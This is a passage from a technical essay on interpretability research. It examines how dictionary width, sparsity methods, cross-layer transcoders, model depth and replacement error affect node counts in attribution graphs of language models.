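while the reconstruction stays perfect for every $\delta$. In one of Chanin and colleagues' simulations, the general concept occurs in 25% of cases and the specific one in 5%, so $p_1 = 0.20$ and $p_2 = 0.05$. The penalty is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. It falls steadily in between, so gradual training can move towards absorption without first making the loss worse. If every decoder vector must have length 1, full absorption costs 0.27, which is still an improvement.

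The formula covers only one family of solutions, and Shi and colleagues note that it doesn't prove the best dictionary always absorbs. But its prediction matches the result of a simulation by Chanin and colleagues, who trained an SAE with four features on data generated from four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside another, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general concept into the specific one and still recovered the other two.

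On a single prompt, absorption lowers the count. Suppose two of the ten concept nodes represent a general concept and a specific case of it, and the specific feature absorbs the general one. The graph then has one node with 20% of the influence and eight with 10% each, and the default threshold keeps seven nodes instead of eight. If the ten concepts formed five such pairs and absorption occurred in all of them, the threshold would keep only four nodes. A feature for a combination such as "blue square" lowers the count in the same way when it replaces separate colour and shape features.

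Across a whole task, absorption can instead increase the count. To explain how a model spells words that start with S, a researcher would need the general feature and every word-specific feature that has absorbed it. Chanin and colleagues warn that describing a behaviour may therefore take many more features than expected.

The "short" case comes from an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features and an average of 59 active per token. The researchers prompted the model to give the first letter of a word. To check independently what the model represents at this layer, they also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the first letter from the activations. The SAE's "starts with S" feature fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which the probe classified correctly.

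On that word, the feature for "short" fired instead. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other feature did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the feature that pointed along the probe's "starts with S" direction. This is strong evidence that the "short" feature carried the information about the first letter.

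Chanin and colleagues then measured how often this happens in SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The absorption rate is the number of detected absorptions divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. The rate rose with both width and sparsity, and Shi and colleagues put the highest averages at about 35%. Chanin and colleagues consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases where one absorbing feature has a much larger effect than any other, so it misses those where several features share the absorption. But it depends on thresholds that they set by hand, and Shi and colleagues point out that there is no estimate of false positives. It also covers only first-letter spelling, where words group naturally by letter.

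It is unclear how far these results apply to attribution graphs, which usually use transcoders rather than SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) state in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that splitting and absorption don't appear in their transcoders by default, although some changes to the training can cause them. However, the "during" test suggests that splitting does occur in cross-layer transcoders. Width may therefore affect the count differently in different types of dictionary.

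### New features and re-descriptions

Not every feature that appears in a wider dictionary comes from splitting or absorption. To tell additions from re-descriptions, Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations, a method they call stitching. It works in four steps:

1. Compare each feature's decoder vector in the larger SAE with every decoder vector in the smaller one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
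2. Classify the feature as new if its closest match is below a threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 Small. Otherwise, classify it as a re-description.
3. Add the new features to the smaller SAE.
4. Swap the re-descriptions in, removing the features in the smaller SAE that they resemble.

The 0.7 threshold comes from an experiment in which the researchers added features to the smaller SAE one at a time. Features below the threshold tended to reduce the SAE's reconstruction error, while those above it tended to increase the error because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

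Leask and colleagues compared an SAE with 768 features to one with 1,536 and classified 657 of the larger SAE's features as new. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE has no similar feature. When that feature was active, the smaller SAE's mean squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 otherwise. The larger SAE's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the new features to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, which closed roughly half the gap in error between the two SAEs.

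Adding new features raised the average number active per token, while swapping in re-descriptions usually lowered it. This helps explain why the total changes so little with width. Leask and colleagues found the same overall pattern in two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but they had to lower the similarity threshold to 0.4. Similarity varies continuously, as Shi and colleagues note, so the number of "new" features depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

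New features can raise the node count by replacing error nodes. Suppose the narrow dictionary has features for only eight of the ten concepts, each carrying 10% of the influence, and one error node carries the other 20%. If the pruning program ranks the error node along with the features, the error node and six features reach the 0.8 threshold, so the feature count is six. When a wider dictionary adds features for the two missing concepts, it takes eight features to reach the threshold, and the graph describes more of the same model's computation.

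Widening a dictionary does all of these things at once, so their combined effect on the count is hard to predict. A direct test would draw graphs of the same prompts in one model with dictionaries of several widths, prune them in the same way and count the nodes. None of the experiments described above included such a count. Ameisen and colleagues came closest by comparing replacement and completeness scores across dictionary sizes. They found that adding features brought large but diminishing gains, but those scores could improve whether the number of features in the graph rose or fell.

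### Is there a right width?

Leask and colleagues argue that no dictionary width yields canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of atomic features, which don't break down into smaller ones. With such a list, researchers could widen each dictionary until it contained every feature on the list and then compare node counts. The stitching results show that small SAEs are incomplete, while large ones contain features that seem to be combinations. For example, a feature for Einstein breaks down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues conclude that the right dictionary size depends on the task, and recommend trying several.

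The stitching results are compatible with the view that wider dictionaries reveal structure that is really in the model. The smaller SAE did worse on text containing "make sure" because it lacked something that the larger one partly supplied. Shi and colleagues also see a limit to the evidence about combinations, because Leask and colleagues broke down the features' decoder vectors but didn't test whether the model itself uses the parts. A model that stores many facts about Einstein might well have a unit for him, even if that unit's direction overlaps with those of "scientist" and "Germany".

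Another test is to retrain a dictionary from a different random starting point, since features that reflect the model's structure should reappear. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this with transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, all with 64 active features per token. They counted a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run. Widening the transcoder from about 32,000 to 1 million features increased the number of recurring features only from 9,800 to 22,000. Their share of all activations fell from 29.6% to 13.7%, or from about 19 of the 64 active features to about 9. At the largest width, most of the features available to a graph of this layer would therefore be specific to one training run.

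Leask and colleagues found much better agreement between SAEs of the same width for GPT-2 Small, where 94% of the features in one run had a close match in the other. But those SAEs had only 3,072 features, and the comparison used only the decoder vectors.

A feature that doesn't recur across training runs may still reflect something real. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that unstable features tend to lie in a lower-dimensional space that does recur. Two runs can then capture the same information but divide it into different features. The training method may also cause some of the instability. In one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's setups, many features stayed close to their random starting directions, so two runs could differ because training hadn't moved the features far enough. Both explanations allow for real fine structure, but they make it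 harder to treat the number of individual features as a property of the model.

Whether to count two features separately can depend on the task being studied. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and words starting with a lowercase "l". A model needs this distinction to copy text correctly, so a researcher studying copying has good reason to keep the features separate. But if the task is to name the first letter and always answer with a capital, both features may do the same job, and a researcher studying spelling could treat them as one.

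Researchers can test whether two child features play the same role by changing each one separately and comparing the effects on later features and on the output. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the features Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small have separate roles. If their effects were the same, counting them separately would only measure how finely the dictionary had divided one step of the computation.

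## Sparsity, transcoder type and model depth

Two dictionaries of equal width can give different node counts for the same computation. One may have more features active at each token, or it may use a separate feature at every layer where the other uses one feature across all layers. The number of layers also affects the node count, but it is a property of the model rather than a dictionary setting.

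### Penalty or TopK

With a sparsity penalty, L0 is whatever results from minimizing the loss, whereas TopK fixes L0 in advance by keeping only the $k$ largest activations at each layer and token.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a sparsity penalty with TopK on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. They trained cross-layer transcoders with 32,768 features per layer and aimed for an L0 of 360 over all layers, or ten per layer. The penalised version used JumpReLU, an activation function that sets any value below a learned threshold to zero, with a penalty on the squared distance between L0 and 360. This penalty fades as L0 approaches the target, so the reconstruction term dominated the loss and L0 stalled at 452. They tested two forms of TopK, one that picks ten features in every layer and one that picks the top 360 from all layers together.

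| Method | L0 over all layers | Lowest and highest L0 in a layer | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with penalty | 452 | 1.35 and 28.49 | 41.2% |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 10 and 10 | 3.0% |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 0.90 and 14.36 | 3.2% |

For the same model, nominal width and target, an L0 of 452 gives about 6,780 active features before pruning on a 15-token prompt, and an L0 of 360 gives 5,400. The widths also differed once dead features, those that didn't fire over about 8 million training tokens, were excluded (last column). The penalised dictionary then had about 19,300 features per layer, compared with almost 32,000 for the TopK versions.

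BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, does not hold L0 fixed after training. It picks the largest activations over a whole batch of tokens, so a researcher who later studies a single prompt has to use a threshold for each feature instead. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiment, those thresholds were too high, and L0 fell from 360 in training to 289 in use.

### Displacement under a fixed number

When features split, TopK limits how many can be active. Suppose ten concepts are present at one layer and token, $k$ is 10, and each concept has one feature. A wider dictionary then splits three of the concepts into three features each, and all nine fire, so representing all ten concepts now takes 16 features. A penalised dictionary can activate all 16 if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty, but TopK drops the six weakest. If each of those six represents an unsplit concept, the graph still has ten feature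 nodes at this layer and token but covers only four concepts. The contributions of the other six concepts end up in the error node.

Training works against this outcome, because a near-duplicate in the top ten takes a place that another feature could have used. Training should therefore favour child features that fire one at a time, or specific features that absorb general ones. This is inferred from the loss function, since Zhuo and colleagues measured accuracy and graph scores and didn't look for splitting.

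The same limit can hide a difference between models. If a larger model represents 15 concepts where a smaller one represents 10, transcoders with $k = 10$ will activate 10 features in both. A penalised dictionary could show the difference, but its L0 also depends on factors unrelated to the number of concepts.

### The same coefficient in two models

The L0 (number of features active at a time) that a given sparsity penalty produces depends partly on the scale of the activations. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for diffusion transformers, which generate an image by removing noise over several steps and process the image and the text prompt in separate streams. With the same penalty coefficient, the image-stream L0 ranged across layers from 137 to 584 in FLUX.1[dev] and from 867 to 2,986 in SD3.5-medium. Width can't explain the higher numbers, because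 SD3.5-medium's dictionaries were half as wide (24,576 features per layer against 49,152, both 16 times the width of the residual stream). At least 3.5% of SD3.5-medium's features were active at a time, compared with at most 1.2% of FLUX.1[dev]'s.

Mazur and colleagues trace the gap to SD3.5-medium's feature activations, which are about ten times smaller. To see why this matters, imagine two models that are identical except that the second one's MLP outputs are $c$ times as large. If all decoder vectors have length 1, its feature activations must also be $c$ times as large. Mazur and colleagues divide the squared error by the variance of the MLP output, which makes the error term the same for both models. The penalty still grows with the activations, so the second model's loss is

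$$L = \text{normalised error} + \lambda\, c\, \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $z$ holds the first model's activations. A coefficient of $\lambda$ in the second model therefore does the work of $c\lambda$ in the first. With $c = 0.1$, the penalty is ten times weaker and many more features fire.

Without the division by variance, the effect reverses. The squared error grows by a factor of $c^2$ and the penalty only by $c$, so the coefficient acts like $\lambda / c$, and the model with smaller activations gets the sparser dictionary. Readers therefore cannot tell from $\lambda$ alone which of two models has the denser dictionary, or even whether larger activations make a dictionary denser or sparser.

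FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium are image models, and they differ in architecture as well as scale, so the size of this gap is weak evidence about language models. But the scaling argument does not depend on images. Zhuo and colleagues avoid the problem by rescaling each layer's activations to a standard size before training. Some MLPs are still harder to imitate than others. With ten features in every layer of Qwen3-8B, the unexplained share of variance ranged from under 4% in the last layer to over 40% in some middle layers.

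The number of nodes left after pruning depends on how influence is spread among the active features, so it doesn't rise in proportion to L0. In FLUX.1[schnell], a faster relative of FLUX.1[dev], Mazur and colleagues drew graphs of features in both streams. The graphs for text features started out smaller than those for image features but were larger after pruning at the same 80% threshold. Influence in the image stream was concentrated in a few strong features, so fewer nodes were needed to reach 80%.

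### Cross-layer transcoders and shorter paths

Per-layer transcoders learn each layer's features separately, so a concept that persists through the model can get a new feature at every layer. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, name this repetition as one reason why attribution graphs grow to hundreds of nodes. A cross-layer transcoder can avoid it. Its prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones:

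$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

Suppose a model detects "Copenhagen" at layer 1 and strengthens that signal at layers 5, 9 and 13. Per-layer transcoders represent this with four features, each activating the next. In a cross-layer transcoder, the layer-1 feature can make all four contributions, using a separate decoder vector for each layer, so the circuit has one node instead of four.

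Ameisen and colleagues measured the difference by the average length of the paths from input tokens to the output, weighted by influence and excluding paths that start at error nodes. (In the earlier example with two features, the paths from the token have two, two and three edges, for a weighted average of about 2.5.) For an analogy about capital cities, the average was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders of the same total width, 10 million features. Since a path with $n$ edges passes through $n - 1$ features, these averages correspond to 1.3 and 2.7 features per path. The node count doesn't necessarily double, because many paths can share a feature.

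On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder combined them all into features at layer 1. Combining features this way shortens the graph and protects against broken chains. If a per-layer dictionary lacks the feature for one link, a researcher can't trace the path back any further.

### The objection that folding hides real steps

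The per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforcing each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph didn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really works this way, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents its mechanism.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated such an error in a toy model where they knew the true circuit because they had set the weights by hand. The model takes four inputs, each true or false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. It does this in two steps:

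1. Four neurons in the first layer detect the four ways in which one of the pairs can differ, such as "a is true and b is false".
2. One neuron in the second layer fires only if both pairs differ.

They then trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the MLP outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder kept the second step, but with enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder activated no second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that recognised whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. When the answer is "true", the real circuit has three active neurons, but the cross-layer transcoder has only one active feature because it omits a step that the model depends on.

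The usual penalty encourages this shortcut. It weights each feature by the length of its concatenated decoder vectors, so a feature that writes vectors of length 1 to four layers has a weight of $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total weight of 4. TopK limits only the number of active features, so writing to more layers does not count against the limit.

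Evidence from language models fits this account. In GPT-2 Small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder also used more features on the first few layers than those layers' low error would seem to require. This evidence doesn't settle the question, because harmless folding of repeated features would produce the same pattern.

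In a more specific case, Gemma-2-2B had to continue the text of a software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, and when Lange and colleagues suppressed them, the model wrote "selling" instead. The same thing happened with a licence they had made up, so the features aren't tied to one memorised text. They found no equivalent features in the cross-layer graph. But the two transcoders came from different teams, so type may not be the only relevant difference. Lange and colleagues also accept that, because the true circuit isn't known, the per-layer graph could be the wrong one.

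One reader of the online version of this work asked for inputs outside the training set on which the cross-layer transcoder gives wrong outputs, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions. Lange liked the test but replied that faithfulness requires more, because two models could multiply numbers by different methods and still agree on every input. Another reader doubted that the missing step matters when a single layer can compute the whole function. Lange answered that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and that the original model took two steps.

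Lange's standard is the relevant one for counting, because a one-step description may predict the outputs well, but its node count doesn't show how many steps the model takes. It is less clear how to fix the problem. Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each decoder vector separately, which would remove the $\sqrt{4}$ discount. A commenter who tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread across layers. If that informal result holds up, the discount is only part of the explanation.

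### Counts in deeper models

A deeper model has more layers at which a signal can be strengthened again, and per-layer transcoders can add a node each time. How much this enlarges a circuit depends on what the extra layers do. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow Qwen model and those of a deeper, independently trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers.

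In Llama 3.1 70B, they compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what is already there. Layers in the second half mostly strengthened existing features, whereas much of the first half tended to erase them. The comparison is coarse, since a layer that writes new features while strengthening old ones would appear only to strengthen. The main results also use only ten maths problems. Still, repeated strengthening produces extra nodes in a per-layer graph.

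The table illustrates the possible effect with two hypothetical models, with 28 and 40 layers, given a 15-token prompt. Both models use the same ten equally influential concepts and strengthen each one at every fourth layer. The table excludes token and error nodes from pruning and assumes that a cross-layer transcoder represents each concept with a single feature.

| Quantity | 28 layers | 40 layers |
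|---|---|---|
| Error nodes before pruning | 420 | 600 |
| Active features, at ten per layer and token | 4,200 | 6,000 |
| Per-layer nodes for the ten concepts | 70 | 100 |
| Per-layer nodes kept at a threshold of 0.8 | 56 | 80 |
| Cross-layer nodes kept at a threshold of 0.8 | 8 | 8 |

With per-layer transcoders, the feature count rises by 43%, the same proportion as the number of layers, although the deeper model does nothing new. The number of error nodes also rises by 43%, because both types of transcoder have one for each layer and token. Their total influence may not rise, since the same amount could be divided among more nodes.

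The extra features don't have to form longer chains. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the output but had little effect on what later layers computed. Many late features may therefore write to the output in parallel. If the repeats of each concept share its influence equally, the threshold still keeps 56 and 80 nodes.

Real increases are likely to be smaller than 43%. The later layers of Llama 3.1 70B generally change the residual stream less than the earlier ones, so some repeated features may be too weak to survive pruning. A deeper model might also strengthen a concept the same number of times as a shallower one, and depth would then add nothing to the count.

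Cross-layer transcoders remove the increase in this example only because the extra layers repeat earlier work. If the deeper model instead used those layers to turn each of the ten concepts into a second one before producing its output, a faithful graph with one node per concept would have 20 nodes and keep 16. If the cross-layer transcoder combined each pair of concepts into one feature, as in the toy model, its graph would still keep eight nodes and would omit the additional step.

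## How replacement error changes the count

Feature nodes represent only the part of a model's computation that the dictionary reproduces. The rest goes into error nodes, which have no inputs and, as Ameisen and colleagues put it, "pop out of nowhere", so the graph doesn't show how the model computed what they contain.

Suppose a token activates $f_1$, which activates $f_2$, then $f_3$, then $f_4$, which promotes the output. If the dictionary lacks $f_2$, an error node takes its place and supplies the input to $f_3$. Nothing leads into that error node, so $f_1$ no longer has a path to the output. Its influence drops to zero, and the graph loses $f_1$ as well as $f_2$.

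In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, this hides most of the computation. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals and partly garbled words, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. They suspect that the dictionary's predictions are poor on such unusual text. A feature count could make this refusal look simpler than the refusal of a plainly worded request, although Haiku presumably needed extra computation to interpret the scrambled one.

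### Error nodes can raise or lower the count

Missing features and broken chains lower the count. Pruning can raise or lower it, because in the published pseudocode error nodes and features both count toward the same threshold.

Suppose a graph has ten features with equal influence, and leave out the token nodes for simplicity. Without any error, each feature has 10% of the influence, and a threshold of 0.8 keeps eight. Now suppose that the ten features share only half the influence and error nodes have the other half:

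| Error nodes | Influence of each feature | Influence of each error node | Features kept | Error nodes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | 8 | 0 |
| Five large ones | 5% | 10% | 6 | 5 |
| A hundred small ones | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 60 |

The five large error nodes rank first and account for 50% of the influence. Six features at 5% each then bring the total to 80%. The hundred small error nodes rank last, so pruning keeps all ten features before it reaches any error nodes. The features and the total error are the same in both cases, but the count is six in the first and ten in the second.

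More generally, let $E$ be the error nodes' share of influence, and suppose all features are equally influential. If every error node ranks above every feature, pruning keeps a fraction $(0.8 - E)/(1 - E)$ of the features. If every feature ranks above every error node, the fraction is $0.8/(1 - E)$, or all of them once $E$ reaches 20%. When $E$ is 20%, pruning therefore keeps 75% to 100% of the features, compared with 80% when there is no error.

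Real graphs can fall anywhere between these extremes. 18L has 17 layers with an MLP, so a 15-token prompt produces 255 error nodes. If their influence is spread evenly, each has little, and the feature count will tend to be too high. If a few error nodes at important tokens have most of the influence, as they may on the scrambled request, the count will tend to be too low. A deeper model would spread the same total error over more nodes, which would tend to raise the feature count.

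Ranking only the features would remove this competition, and the threshold would then keep eight features in all three rows of the table. But this ranking can't restore features that lost their path to the output because of an error node.

### How error compounds along a path

The replacement score, which is the share of influence that starts from input tokens, depends on both the amount of error and the length of the paths. Suppose that every node gets a share $e$ of its input from error nodes. Someone walking backwards from the output then has a probability of $1 - e$ of avoiding an error at each step. The probability of avoiding one for $n$ steps in a row is

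$$R \approx (1 - e)^n$$

If $e$ really is the same at every node, the completeness score $C$ is simply $1 - e$, because it averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors. The replacement score should therefore be about $C^n$. The scores and path lengths that Ameisen and colleagues report for 18L allow a rough check:

| Transcoder type | Completeness | Average path length | Predicted replacement score | Reported replacement score |
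|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The close match is partly luck. The path lengths come from the capital-cities analogy, but the scores come from a different prompt, which the model completes with "telephone". The average lengths also include only paths that reach a token. Longer paths are more likely to reach an error first, so these averages are too low and the predictions somewhat too high.

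The per-layer replacement score is lower under the formula mainly because the paths have more steps at which to lose influence. Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the graph scores across their evaluation prompts more than any other change to the method.

Longer paths may also explain why the cross-layer transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, have replacement scores of only about 0.6 even though their completeness is about 0.90, compared with 0.80 for 18L. By the formula, their paths would be between 4.6 and 5 steps long, about twice as long as the cross-layer paths in 18L. If deeper models generally have longer paths, their dictionaries must have less error per step to reach the same replacement score.

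To see how compounding affects the count, take a single chain of nine features between a token and the output. Each feature, and the output itself, gets a share $e$ of its input from its own error node and the rest from the node before it. The table applies the published pruning rule with a threshold of 0.8:

| Error share at each step | Influence that reaches the token | Features kept |
|---|---|---|
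| 10% | 35% | 8 |
| 20% | 11% | 8 |
| 30% | 3% | 5 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2 |

The model uses the same nine features in every row. Moderate error barely affects the count, even when only 11% of the influence gets back to the token. At 30% error per step, the earliest features have less influence than the error nodes near the output, and pruning removes them. If a small model's dictionary had 20% error per step and a large model's had 30%, identical chains would give counts of eight for the small model and five for the large one, so the larger model would appear to have the smaller circuit.

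### Does error grow with model size?

This bias would be systematic if larger models had more replacement error. The two models in *Circuit Tracing* seem to fit that pattern. These are the figures that Ameisen and colleagues give for the largest dictionary of each:

| Quantity | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features over all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| L0 over all layers | 88 | 235 |
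| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Sparsity penalty | Same for every dictionary size | Raised for larger dictionaries |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Training data | Pretraining text | Pretraining and fine-tuning text |

Haiku's dictionary has three times as many features, activates more of them per token, and was trained on five times as much text. Each of these would normally reduce the error, but Haiku's error is nearly twice as high, which suggests that its MLPs are harder to imitate.

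Size may not be the cause. Only Haiku was fine-tuned, and the dictionaries were trained on different kinds of text. The sparsity penalties also differed, and a stronger penalty generally increases error. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's depth or width, so outsiders can't work out how many features are available or active per layer. Haiku's 235 active features may have to cover more layers than 18L's 88. These explanations can't be separated with only one dictionary of each size per model.

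*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) provides a better controlled test. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on OpenAI models of different sizes that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Every SAE had 32 active features per token and read the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. Larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width increased.

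This is the strongest evidence that error grows with model size at a fixed width and sparsity, though it concerns SAEs at one layer rather than transcoders throughout a model. With the number of active features fixed at 32, the larger error has two possible explanations. A larger model may represent more concepts at once, so that 32 features miss more of them, or its activations may be harder to approximate for some other reason. Only the first would mean that the larger model uses more features at a time.

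### Error that widening doesn't remove

Widening the larger model's dictionary would be the obvious remedy. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for GPT-4's error as a function of the SAE's width $n$ and its number of active features $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider, but the second doesn't depend on width, so it sets a floor on the error. With the fitted values and $k = 32$, the formula gives an error of about 42% for 131,000 features and 30% for 16.8 million, with a floor of about 20%. Quadrupling the number of active features to 128 lowers the floor only to about 18%.

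Zhuo and colleagues measured the effect of width on transcoders for Qwen3-8B. Doubling the number of features per layer cut the error by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features cut it by about 9%. If Haiku's error followed the same trend, matching 18L's 11.5% by widening alone would take about 1.6 billion features, roughly 50 times its 30 million. However, they tested only widths from 8,192 to 32,768, which is too narrow a range to rule out a floor on the error, and a floor could make 11.5% unreachable at any width.

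In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error vector from the original activation. This split the error into a predictable part and a nonlinear remainder. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the predictable part shrank as the SAEs got wider at fixed L0, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant.

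The difference affects what an error node is likely to contain. If the error consists of features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet, a wider dictionary will eventually turn it into feature nodes. The nonlinear part seems to contain fewer such features. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, the ones for the nonlinear part had higher error and less interpretable features. The nonlinear part still damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

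Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If transcoders behave the same way, large error nodes at particular tokens in a prompt will tend to remain when the dictionary grows. Raising L0 did reduce the nonlinear part of the error, but it also increases the number of active features before pruning, which can change the count by itself.

How much width reduces error also depends on the layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used 844 published SAEs to fit a separate scaling law to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They compared these laws with four geometric properties of the activations at each layer, including intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which the activations vary locally) and curvature. Together, the four properties were better than the layer's depth alone at predicting how quickly error fell as width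 increased.

In real models, intrinsic dimension and curvature both change from layer to layer, so their effects are hard to separate. Zaher and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on 150 artificial datasets, varying the two properties independently. A higher intrinsic dimension made error fall more slowly with width, while greater curvature left more error at the largest width. A dictionary of straight directions fits a curved surface poorly however many features it has, which may account for part of the error floor.

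They fitted the two Gemma models separately, so they didn't test whether model size matters. Most layers also had only two widths in common, too few to estimate a floor. But the variation between layers weakens the results from any single layer, including those of Gao and colleagues. A layer five-sixths of the way through a small model could differ in geometry from the corresponding layer of a large one, and the gap in error might differ at other layers of the same models.

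### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers measure replacement error in at least three ways. Activation error compares a dictionary's predicted activations with the true ones. Graph scores measure how much of the influence on one output comes from error nodes. Output match compares the model's normal next-token predictions with those it makes when the dictionary's predicted activations replace the true ones, without error terms to correct them. A dictionary can do well on one measure and badly on another.

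Zhuo and colleagues computed activation error and both graph scores for four cross-layer transcoders of the same nominal width. The graph scores are averages over the same 100 prompts:

| Method | L0 over all layers | Activation error | Replacement score | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| BatchTopK across layers, with thresholds | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
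| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

JumpReLU has the worst activation error but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its higher L0, which provides more feature paths through which influence can flow.

The scores add up the absolute values of edges, so features that cancel each other out can lower the error's share. Suppose that features supply a net input of 6 to a node and an error node supplies 4. If all the features push in the same direction, the error's share is 4 out of 10, or 40%. If some features contribute a total of +10 and others −4, their net input is still 6, but the absolute values add up to 18, and the error's share falls to 22%. A dictionary with more active features has more opportunities for such cancellation, so its scores could improve even if its predictions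 don't.

L0 can't explain all the differences in the table, however. BatchTopK has fewer active features than TopK within each layer and a higher activation error, but their replacement scores are nearly the same. Where the features are active may also matter. Choosing the top features across all layers moves some of them from the last layers to the middle ones, where error is highest. With TopK, this raised the activation error in nine layers and lowered it in 27. The average activation error fell by only about half a percentage point, while the replacement score rose by 0.04. The activation error in the table weights every layer equally, whereas the replacement score gives more weight to errors that influence the output. The smaller gaps in the table, such as JumpReLU's lead of 0.012 over TopK within each layer, could still be due to the choice of prompts.

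Shabalin and Piotrowski found a sharper disagreement between activation error and output match. They built a replacement for the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B from the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones at each token. At first it did badly on both measures. They then trained one linear map per layer to adjust the output of the neurons they kept. The adjusted version matched the model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, though its activation error was still much higher. They conclude that transcoders use some of their features to represent structure in the activations that hardly affects the model's predictions.

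The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear maps were trained partly to match the model's output, while transcoders are normally trained only on activations. Even so, it shows that lower activation error doesn't guarantee better predictions. Graph scores gave a third ranking. With 10 to 100 active units, the published Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but the TopK transcoders didn't.

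Shabalin and Piotrowski also note that a graph containing every neuron would have a replacement score of 1.0, because nothing would be missing. Such a graph would have an enormous number of nodes, so we can infer little about a circuit's size from a high replacement score unless we also know the number of active units.

The scale used for output match can also change how large the replacement error seems. When Gao and colleagues put their SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss in prediction quality that would result from setting the same activations to zero. Even a poor SAE scores high on this scale, because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive. The researchers prefer another comparison, in which GPT-4 with the SAE predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

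Activation error and output match tend to change together when everything else is held fixed. Gao and colleagues found a regular relationship between them when they changed only the SAE's width. The relationship differed between activation functions, though, and TopK SAEs gave better output match than the alternatives at the same activation error. Activation error is thus more useful for comparing dictionaries of one design than for comparing designs. It is less clear whether it is equally informative across model sizes, since the same percentage of error could compound through more layers in a deeper model and affect the output more. Hanna and Ameisen provide more direct evidence on this by reporting output match for transcoders across several sizes of Qwen-3.

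### Removing the error nodes

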